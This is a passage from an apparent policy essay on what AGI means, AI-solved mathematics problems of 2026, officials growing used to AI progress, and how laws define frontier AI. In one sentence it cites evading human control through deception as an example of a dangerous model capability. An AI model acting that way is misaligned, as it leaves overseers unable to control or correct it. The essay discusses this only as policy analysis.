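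Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the people announcing AGI, rather than skeptics, moved the goalposts, because the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar settings and now often means high benchmark scores. They have a point about the history. But their claim that models remain brittle outside curated tests predates September, when GPT-6 Astra learned to navigate unfamiliar worlds. They also cite forecasts that AI will add little to productivity, but productivity depends on how firms use AI as well as on how intelligent it is.

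Chen and colleagues have a more basic disagreement with Chollet about what "intelligence" means, and no further test score will settle it. Critics had pointed out that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year. Chollet could accept this and still say that the faster learner is more intelligent.

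Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how far such differences reach. He took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and judged it under six approaches using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| What the approach counts | Is the claim established? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
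| Place on a scale of breadth and depth of ability | No |
| Profile across the abilities psychologists measure in people | No |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | No |
| Ability to replace human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is too confused | Declines to answer |

He did all the scoring himself, and some of the verdicts may already be out of date. His evidence on skill acquisition included the best competition score of 2025, 24% on ARC-AGI-2. After the scores of late 2026, a "no" on skill acquisition would need a new argument. Facts about the machines therefore do matter once someone has chosen a definition. Some researchers would rather not choose one, and *Intelligence Is Not General. It Never Was* describes a February 2026 preprint in which Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and two colleagues proposed giving up the concept of AGI.

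The argument resumed in September after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Without either, there is little to check, which is one reason why AGI would make a poor trigger for a law. Gary Marcus responded with a list of ten tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. Both agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality.

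In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), Melanie Mitchell argued that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and that we lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants researchers to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was picking up cues from its questioners. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, gives a modern equivalent. A neural network learned to recognise malignant skin lesions partly by detecting rulers, which often appeared in photographs of malignant lesions.

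Mitchell also doubts that people are as general as the debate assumes. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that our generality comes more from living among other people than from individual intelligence. In the same interview, held in March, she said she didn't think language models yet had the kind of world model needed to deal with novelty. Six months later, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar environments into compact models of their rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. That looks a lot like the world model she had said was missing, at least for small artificial worlds. A good way to check would be to use her methods, such as changing a game in ways that wouldn't trouble a person and seeing whether the model can still play it.

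## Famous mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

Famous open problems in mathematics are unusually clean tests of AI, although nobody designed them for that purpose. Mathematicians stated them decades in advance, and no one could train a model on the answers because nobody knew them. AI solved several in 2026. Leading mathematicians accept this, but many say that solving problems was only ever a means to understanding. Whether that response is an example of the AI effect depends largely on whether they said the same before AI solved the problems.

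### Three results

**Unit distance (May).** The problem is to find how many pairs of dots can be exactly one centimetre apart when n dots are drawn on a sheet of paper. In a square grid with one-centimetre gaps, each dot away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about two pairs per dot. Shrinking the gaps to a fifth of a centimetre raises this to about six pairs per dot, because each dot then has 12 partners. Some are five gaps away along a row or column, and others are three gaps across and four up, or the reverse, which is the same distance because 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids can do better still, but the gains come very slowly. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, so that the number of pairs per dot grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an infinite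 family of arrangements in which the number grows like a fixed power of n. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

**Navier–Stokes (September).** The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. The official problem statement allows such a force. Just before that, Tao (2026), a Fields medallist at UCLA, had explained the idea behind a similar AI-assisted result for related equations by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They add a small, fine ripple to a flow, and the larger motion amplifies it exponentially. The ripple becomes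 the dominant motion just in time to amplify an even finer one, and so on.

**Invariant subspaces (December).** When a globe spins, the line through its poles stays in place, and the plane through its equator turns but remains the same plane. Mathematicians call such a line or plane an invariant subspace. In a complex space with two or more dimensions, but finitely many, every linear transformation has one. The question was whether this also holds in Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions, for transformations that never stretch anything by more than some fixed factor. On 2 December, Anthropic published a counterexample that its model Claude had found. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three independent checking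 programs. The site also confirmed that the proof concerned Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, a wider class for which people already had counterexamples.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came in November and concerned the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859. The hypothesis limits the error in a formula that estimates how many prime numbers lie below any given number. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

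On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. In his account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Instead of publishing a paper, he released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026), Alpöge's attempt at a written version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

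The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone could make a hard theorem trivial by changing a definition, and a computer check would still accept the proof, so they had compared the theorem with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted earlier. Several independently written programs had also accepted the proof. The communities congratulated Alpöge and looked forward to mathematicians explaining the proof's new ideas.

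*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collected the first reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who compiled the code himself, called it "an historic moment". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, but said that 17 million lines of Lean would not satisfy mathematicians and that extracting the ideas would take years. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three results from that day in order of how "digested" they were. A readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations came first, followed by a proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up without any outside force, which still needed a proper write-up, and then the Riemann proof.

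Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Although people could read Masullo's proof, it probably didn't work, and nobody could read the other proof, which did work.

### Solving as a proxy for understanding

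Three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) posted a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding.

The medallists argue that the solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could solve one without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. AI companies can now produce a solution and rush to announce it without isolating the new ideas or citing earlier work. The medallists fear that if companies do this often enough, they will use up good problems without giving anyone the understanding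 that used to come with the answers.

This resembles the chess case, where a new method produced the result without the quality people thought the result indicated. However, Deep Blue's critics were discussing whether the machine was intelligent, while the medallists don't deny that these models are intelligent. They object to what mathematicians get out of the result, so their declaration is not discounting in the usual sense.

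The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) come closer to discounting in *After Math*, where they deny that AI really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check mechanically, from an intelligible one, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very complicated one without first understanding why the theorem was true. In their view, OpenAI supplied an answer but not a solution, which needs both kinds of proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that helps De Toffoli and Duede's case. It shows that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it, so the computer didn't check the argument that people can read.

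### What mathematicians said before

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, took much the same view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Collas (2026) recalls in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding rather than how they prove theorems. Thurston also discussed the four-colour theorem, a result about colouring maps that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. He thought the controversy over their proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness and came from people's desire to understand why the theorem was true.

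Thurston had a personal reason to rank understanding above complete proofs, since Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised him a year earlier for announcing a major theorem without proving it fully. But he was writing decades before language models could prove theorems, so he wasn't reacting to their success.

The idea for the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* came from a workshop in September 2025, before any of the 2026 results (Leiden University, 2026). When the declaration appeared in June, its co-author Harris (2026) wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. On 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes might "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. He added that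 the answer would hardly change weather forecasting, so most of its value lay in what people learned while working towards it. He could already see, however, that such a solution was becoming likely.

But mathematicians did much to make solving famous problems look like the highest achievement in their field. Erdős offered money for settling the unit distance problem, and Clay offered $1 million for each of seven problems. The economist Gans points out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026) that mathematicians picked those seven themselves, then spent what should have been one of their most exciting weeks worrying. Clay does say, as De Toffoli and Duede note, that a proof matters because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding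 matters more than results. But he says that universities and journals have always rewarded output, and that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing it.

*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) may be the most damaging criticism of the declaration, because Gowers is a Fields medallist who agrees with much of it. He doesn't accept that understanding is the primary goal for everyone. In an essay he wrote about 25 years ago, he described a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

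So the medallists' standard existed before machines met an older one. But they present it as the goal of the whole profession, which it never quite was. Making their complaint would mean a change of standard for someone who used to care mainly about who solved the problem first, but not for a mathematician like Thurston.

The four-colour theorem is also a useful precedent for judging De Toffoli and Duede's argument. Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof, but they came to regard the theorem as proved and credited the two men. By that precedent, AI did solve Navier–Stokes, though in a way that people find unsatisfying. Denying that it solved the problem holds AI to a stricter standard than mathematicians applied to their colleagues.

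### What would satisfy the critics?

De Toffoli and Duede at least state a condition that a machine could meet, which is an important test of a new standard. The machine would have to supply an intelligible proof. The invariant subspace paper may be a good candidate. According to Go Check Yourself, Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed it and improved its presentation, so at least some people have followed the argument. If mathematicians find the paper's ideas useful, anyone whose only objection to the Navier–Stokes proof was that it was hard to learn from should count this one as a solution.

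De Toffoli and Duede add that even then mathematics wouldn't be finished, because mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions and educate people. This is true, but these activities would be too open-ended to serve as a test that a machine could pass or fail. Doğan also questions whether AI will become extremely good at proving theorems while staying weak at the other parts of mathematics.

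It is hard to find statements from before 2026 of what AI would have to do to impress mathematicians. The London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, written when the best models seemed comparable to very good graduate students, describes a machine winning the medal as "reassuringly distant". That suggests a high standard but doesn't specify what a machine would have to do to meet it.

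Some reservations concern originality rather than understanding. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Gowers calls the unit distance result a "milestone", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls it the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself. But several experts quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, since such proofs usually need new insights. This is a fair comment on the problem, but it doesn't count against the AI, because the conjecture was false and nobody could have proved it.

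The same article quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying that the model had not invented "something fundamentally new". He had an incentive to promote the result, so hurt pride can't explain his view. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto thought the machine's advantage was that it can work on difficult mathematics for longer without getting overwhelmed.

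Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes a more positive view of the dispute in *Two responses*. He argues that if famous problems turn out not to be especially hard for AI, that is itself a discovery, because people thought they required exceptional human ingenuity. Hofstadter said much the same about chess, but with less enthusiasm.

### Are people getting used to it?

There are hints of habituation in the news. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) presented the Riemann proof as the second such claim in recent months. *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (Kowal, 2026), a report on the invariant subspace result for the Polish site CHIP, remarked that Claude had made similar news in recent weeks. But reporters often mention earlier events to give context, and Kowal still thought the result might lead to a small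 revolution.

A result can also get little attention because a bigger one came out at the same time. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the November proof of Navier–Stokes blow-up would have been huge news if the Riemann proof hadn't come out on the same day. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 results in October, and that by mid-November nobody had run the strictest Lean checks on many of them. People may not have had time to check so many.

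A fair test would compare coverage of similarly important results over the same number of weeks. The unit distance counterexample in May and the invariant subspace counterexample in December might be suitable, but the second was only days old in early December, and a few articles can't establish a trend.

Specialists, at least, still sound interested. In May, Gowers (2026) wrote that everyone kept having to revise their assessments of AI's mathematical ability upwards. In August, he opened a post with background for readers in the distant future, by which he meant "a month from now, say".

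## Defining "advanced AI" by comparison with existing systems

A law that applied only to AGI would be subject to the dispute over whether AGI has arrived. A regulator can avoid this dispute by comparing AI systems with each other instead of with people. Such a comparison might also counter the AI effect by stopping officials from taking progress for granted.

### The argument

The case for this remedy runs roughly as follows:

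1. Officials get used to AI progress, so each new system impresses them less than it should.
2. A category such as AGI doesn't help, because people can always say that the real thing is still to come.
3. A category defined by the best existing systems always has members, or at least near-members.
4. Officials who use such a category will therefore keep looking at what is new.

Nobody seems to have published all of this as a single argument. The closest source is Maas (2023), *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, which reviews 101 definitions of terms for advanced AI. Maas writes in one sentence that comparing models with each other "may be useful" against observers' tendency to get used to rapid progress, then raises objections. He makes the point about AGI in a different part of the review, where he warns that people who govern AI could fall for a version of the AI effect in which "real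 AGI" is always around the corner and rarely a system already in use. He doesn't connect the two passages.

The claim that officials get used to progress still rests mostly on the analogy with weather. The warning about AGI is better supported after this year's disputes. Maas adds that a term can delay regulation just by sounding speculative, even if the systems it describes are close to being built, and that a system can do serious harm without being fully general.

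Whether a comparative category always has members depends on its wording, and some of the definitions in use can never have any.

### What happens when the year is left out

The best-known dated comparison is in a footnote to Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda on how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. Dafoe writes that "advanced AI" gestures towards "systems substantially more capable (and dangerous) than existing (2018) systems", which need not have the generality that "AGI" implies. The phrase "gestures towards" suggests that he didn't intend a strict definition. He doesn't mention habituation, and he may have added the year only to tell later readers what "existing" meant, since he planned to keep updating the agenda.

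The year still matters because it lets anyone check the claim later. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable than anything that existed in 2018. Danger is harder to judge, but some models have probably met that condition too. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their latest models this spring because the models were so good at attacking and defending computer systems. Read literally, the 2018 footnote implies that advanced AI is already here.

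When Maas quotes this definition, he replaces "(2018)" with an ellipsis. A reader will then naturally take "existing systems" to mean those that exist at the time of reading, not those of 2018. Under this interpretation, no system could ever count as advanced AI, because no existing system can be substantially more capable than the best existing systems.

Some people define "advanced AI" by comparison with existing systems. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide written when GPT-4 was the leading model, quotes a specialist who uses the term for systems "significantly more sophisticated than the ones we have now". This definition is sensible for talking about the future, but it would be useless in a law. Like Elaine Rich's definition of AI, it has the AI effect built in, because a system no longer qualifies once it exists.

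Small differences in wording therefore decide whether a comparative definition covers any real system:

| Wording | Existing systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| "substantially more capable (and dangerous) than existing (2018) systems" | All that are dangerous enough and far enough ahead of 2018 |
| The same without the year | None |
| "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | None, except perhaps a new model on the day it comes out |
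| "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | The best model and any that equal it |
| "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" | Several of the best |

The wording with "exceed" alone comes from Maas's collection. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* uses "match or exceed", which is a moving comparison only if "today" means the day someone reads it. The last wording is by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, who also required a model to differ from others in its scale, design or mix of abilities. Only the moving comparisons that include "match" or "close to" always cover at least one system, so the argument for comparison works only with one of these.

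### The same rule a year later

The difference between moving and dated comparisons is easiest to see with numbers. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. A comparative definition doesn't need a score that corresponds to AGI or a human baseline, and the index had neither at launch, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. In September, Epoch had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year.

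Suppose a regulator defines frontier AI as any model within 10 points of the best. In November 2026 the cutoff is 164, and both models are in the class. If the trend continues, the best score a year later is 188 and the cutoff is 178. Both models have then dropped out, although neither has changed. A model that starts d points behind the best stays in the class for

(10 − d) ÷ 14 years

GPT-6 Astra, which starts 5 points behind, leaves after a little over four months, while Fable 5.2, which starts at the top, leaves after eight to nine.

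Now suppose that the regulator fixes the cutoff at 164 for good, meaning within 10 points of the best system of November 2026. Both models stay in, and so does every later model that reaches 164:

| November | Best score | Moving cutoff | Dated cutoff | Gap between the best score and the dated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 174 | 164 | 164 | 10 |
| 2027 | 188 | 178 | 164 | 24 |
| 2028 | 202 | 192 | 164 | 38 |
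| 2031 | 244 | 234 | 164 | 80 |

The dated class can become very large. Classes defined by a fixed amount of training compute have the same problem, as counts cited by Sexton show. At least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025, and one projection for 2030 is 357. A regulator with enough staff to examine 30 models closely would need about twelve times as many staff to examine 357, and by then many of those models would be unremarkable.

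Officials can raise a fixed cutoff, but they may have to do it often. Maas gives the example of American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The threshold started at 195 million operations a second, and the government had to update it six times within a decade as ordinary computers caught up. In principle, a moving comparison avoids these updates because the cutoff rises automatically, but somebody still has to keep testing the models to find out where it is.

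Under the moving rule, developers' obligations would also end soonest when AI was improving fastest. If the best score rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, GPT-6 Astra would leave the class after about two months. If progress stopped, no model would ever leave, and the class would grow as slower developers caught up. An official who judged progress by the number of frontier models could easily mistake slow progress for fast, or the reverse.

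### Ten points of what?

A rule of "within 10 points" seems to rely on 10 points being the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to conclude they are 50% better.

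The index has units because of a choice about how to turn benchmark results into capability. Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. If α is 1, a model exactly level with the benchmark scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Going from 50% to 73% therefore counts as the same improvement as going from 73% to 88%, but only because the curve has that shape. Other curves fit the data just as well.

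Lewis accepts that a different curve would not change the broad picture much. He is more worried about the benchmarks, because researchers design them to distinguish the leading models of the day. If new benchmarks separate models more and more finely, the index could keep rising steadily while real progress slowed. He estimates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as earlier ones, and suspects that this explains some of the apparent acceleration in 2024, though he calls the evidence far from conclusive. If he is right, 10 points on the index now cover a narrower range of real ability than they used to, so models would drop out of the moving class sooner under the same rule.

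Whether an older model stays covered can depend on the scale used. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, as 719. Epoch AI found when it launched its index that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. By that estimate, Opus 4.6 was about 6.5 points ahead, so Opus 4.5 would have stayed within a 10-point window. But if the regulator had covered every model within five hours of the longest time horizon, Opus 4.5 would have dropped out immediately, because it was just over seven hours behind. Both rules sound reasonable, and if Lewis is right, no fact about capability makes one of them correct.

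His objection is much weaker against rules that depend only on which of two models is better, since he thinks the order of models still roughly holds. "At least as capable as GPT-6 Astra" is a dated comparison of this kind. It would also keep its meaning if the scale changed, unlike the number 164. Epoch AI, which calls the scale arbitrary, has set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revisit these values. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale.

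A moving comparison could also use rank, for instance by covering the ten best models. But a model's rank depends on how often companies release new ones. Lewis imagines Anthropic releasing a much stronger model either all at once or as 100 small upgrades. Under a ten-best rule, the small upgrades would push every competitor's model out of the class, along with Anthropic's own older models, which people might still be using. Counting one model per developer would prevent this. Sexton's list of the frontier models of May 2026 does so in effect, with one model from each of seven companies, but he doesn't say how far behind the best a model can be and still count.

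### Which comparison counters habituation?

People whose idea of normal weather shifts every few years lose track of the total change. A moving comparison has the same defect, but worse, because its baseline is always the present. An official with a 10-point rule would read in both 2027 and 2028 that a few models were within 10 points of the best. Sexton writes that each new generation of models "resets the questions" that policymakers have to ask. That is good advice for dealing with the newest model, but someone who asks only the new questions won't find out how much has changed since the old ones were asked.

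With a dated comparison, the official would read that the best model was 24 points above the 2026 cutoff, and a year later that it was 38 points above it. The cutoff would be a fixed baseline, like the average against which Moore and colleagues measured the weather.

However, people can also get used to a label. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* asks what percentage of systems will count as "advanced" in a few years. If nearly all of them do, the word will no longer draw attention to anything. It is also no longer news that some systems are far beyond the best of 2018, because the first ones passed that threshold years ago.

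The dated form is better at countering habituation, but mainly as a way of measuring change. It is a poor guide to which of several hundred models an official should look at today, and the moving form is much better for that. A regulator could use a moving comparison to choose which models to examine, and keep a few old models for comparison in its reports. Officials could then give the old and new models the same tasks and describe the difference, instead of relying on points whose meaning may change. They would need the companies to keep the old models running.

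### Why Toner and Fist prefer a moving frontier

Work on regulating frontier AI offers a better reason to use a moving comparison, one that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. Toner and Fist summarised what they learned from a series of workshops on the subject, which two American think tanks held with people from academia, industry and civil society. They distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above some threshold of riskiness. The cutting edge can be "thin", with only models of unprecedented capabilities or scale, or "thicker", with some models slightly behind as well. On the index in mid-November 2026, a thin frontier would include only models that had reached a new high, while the 10-point rule gives a thicker one.

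Toner and Fist prefer to define "frontier" models as those at the cutting edge, partly because that is what people ordinarily mean by the word. Their main reason is that nobody knows how general-purpose models will develop, so governments should start by finding out more about the newest ones. They suggest a registry to which developers would report details such as a model's training compute and test results, along with their own security practices. A regulator could set this up quickly, but it could not yet sort models by risk because experts had not agreed on a set of tests for dangerous capabilities.

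This makes it more plausible that a comparative definition would keep officials' attention on what is new. If developers must report on each new model, officials will hear about it whether or not it impresses them. The early exit of GPT-6 Astra is also less worrying, because by then the regulator should have learned most of what it wanted to know. The regulator can choose how wide to make the frontier by deciding how long it wants to receive reports. At 14 points of progress a year, following each record-setting model for two years would take a 28-point window.

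But governments also want to prevent harm, and a model doesn't become safer when a better one comes out. Maas warns that a rule tied to a "moving wavefront" could fail to cover models the frontier has passed. A model that seems harmless in its first tests may become dangerous later if people modify it or combine it with other tools. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* adds that more people, and more kinds of people, will have access to models behind the frontier. Toner and Fist accept that governments will probably have to manage risks from older and more specialised models too, perhaps under separate rules.

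They also doubt that a regulator could define the frontier by training compute alone, because strict duties would give developers a reason to understate their compute. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many people have responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. A benchmark index may be open to similar evasion, since a developer just inside the 10-point window would have little reason to seek the highest score its model could get.

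### Defining frontier AI by danger

The main alternative is to define the class by the harm the models could cause. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) use "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon and evading human control through deception.

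Maas thinks a fixed list of dangerous capabilities would be less prone to drift over time, and that definitions based on risk may be the most promising for regulators. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon would meet a definition based on such a list however many better models appear, and whether or not officials still find it remarkable. This is a considerable advantage over a comparison with existing systems, which shifts as those systems improve.

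Definitions based on dangerous capabilities are also open to discounting. A company could always say that its model told a novice nothing that wasn't in a library, just as critics can say that a clever machine isn't really intelligent. Anderljung and colleagues worry more about the opposite, that regulators will keep adding to the list of dangerous capabilities until the rules overburden developers. They also point out that the class can change for good reasons, since models with a dangerous capability may no longer need special rules if society gets better at defending itself against it.

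A harder problem is identifying dangerous models in time to act. Anderljung and colleagues want developers to know before training a model whether the rules will apply to it, but they concede that there was no rigorous way to predict this. They also thought that no model in use in 2023 was dangerous enough to qualify, so a class limited to models that already had dangerous capabilities would have been empty. They therefore defined the class as models that could have such capabilities. To find these models, they suggest starting with those that advance the state of the art, so in practice their definition begins with a comparison that shifts as AI improves. They admit that their definition is too imprecise for regulation.

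One option in their appendix combines the two approaches. The regulator would compare new models with the most capable models shown *not* to be dangerous. Suppose inspectors examine GPT-6 Astra and find nothing that would pose a severe risk. Models they expect to be weaker are then exempt, and the rules apply only to models that score above 169. If the inspectors later clear Fable 5.2 as well, the cutoff rises to 174. If the next model scores 180 and they find that it can help novices make weapons, the cutoff stays at 174, and that model remains covered even after others overtake it.

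Under this rule, the cutoff rises only when somebody has examined a model and found it safe enough. That is a better reason to raise it than a company's release of a stronger model, which raises the cutoff under an ordinary moving comparison even if nobody has learned anything about the older models.

Such comparisons can mislead because a model can be behind overall and still be more dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model with less training compute and data than a cleared one may use a better algorithm, so inspectors can't safely exempt it just because it is smaller. An overall score would not solve this, because a model with a mediocre average could be unusually good at biology. In an extreme case, researchers used a specialised drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical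 weapons. That program has no general abilities for the index to measure. Anderljung and colleagues also leave such programs out of their definition, because they think more targeted rules would suit these programs better.

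## The frontier AI definitions of Bletchley and Seoul, and the EU AI Act

Governments have tried comparative definitions. Britain used one in 2023 to set the scope of the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and sixteen companies adopted a version of it in Seoul six months later. The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties based on a similar comparison. But a traditional chess program probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, which looks like an example of the AI effect.

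### "Today's most advanced models"

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that are "highly capable", can do many kinds of task, and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It excludes powerful but narrow systems such as AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3.

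The officials didn't say who decides which models are the most advanced, or which day "today" is. This mattered little at the time, because they offered the definition only "for the purposes of the Summit", which lasted two days, and said the paper was not government policy. But it matters to anyone who reuses the definition. If "today" means late 2023, every general-purpose model as good as GPT-4 is still frontier AI, whereas if it means the day of reading, GPT-4 itself stopped qualifying long ago. The government updated the web page in April 2025, but the page still lists Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini more than a year earlier.

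At the summit itself, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a slightly different wording. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also counts narrow AI "that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" as frontier AI. This would include programs like the drug-discovery tool that searched for toxic molecules. But as worded, the definition also requires narrow AI to match today's most advanced models, and it is hard to say which of a chatbot's abilities a chemistry program should match. The drafters probably just wanted to include dangerous narrow systems.

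None of this created legal duties. The countries affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to sustain it "as capabilities continue to increase". This resolution was the closest the summit came to the idea that officials need help to keep noticing progress, but it would have made equal sense under a different definition of frontier AI.

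### What the companies promised in Seoul

The AGORA policy database's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai among the companies that signed in May 2024. Their definition kept "match or exceed" but dropped "today's", and it covered "models or systems" where the British one had covered only "models". Adding "systems" is useful because a model can do more when engineers connect it to a web browser or let it carry out a plan step by step.

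Without "today's", the definition is most naturally read as a comparison that changes as the best models improve. The companies' promises have no end date, so each company presumably has to judge whether each new model or system it builds matches the best models of that moment. No one else makes that judgment for it. The promises cover only frontier models and systems, so they don't apply to a model that the company decides isn't at the frontier.

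Taken literally, "match or exceed" is also very narrow. On the Epoch Capabilities Index in early November 2026, only Claude Fable 5.2 would have qualified, since GPT-6 Astra was five points behind. Fifteen of the sixteen companies would then have had no obligations, and most of them would have had little apparent reason to sign. They must have taken "match" to mean something like "belong in the same class as", but the text doesn't specify how far behind a model can be and still qualify.

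The text is also unclear about whether a model still counts as frontier AI after others overtake it. The companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which lasts for as long as people use a model. Yet on a strict reading, a company could stop assessing its model on the day a rival released a better one. The promise makes sense only if a model that was once at the frontier continues to count as frontier AI.

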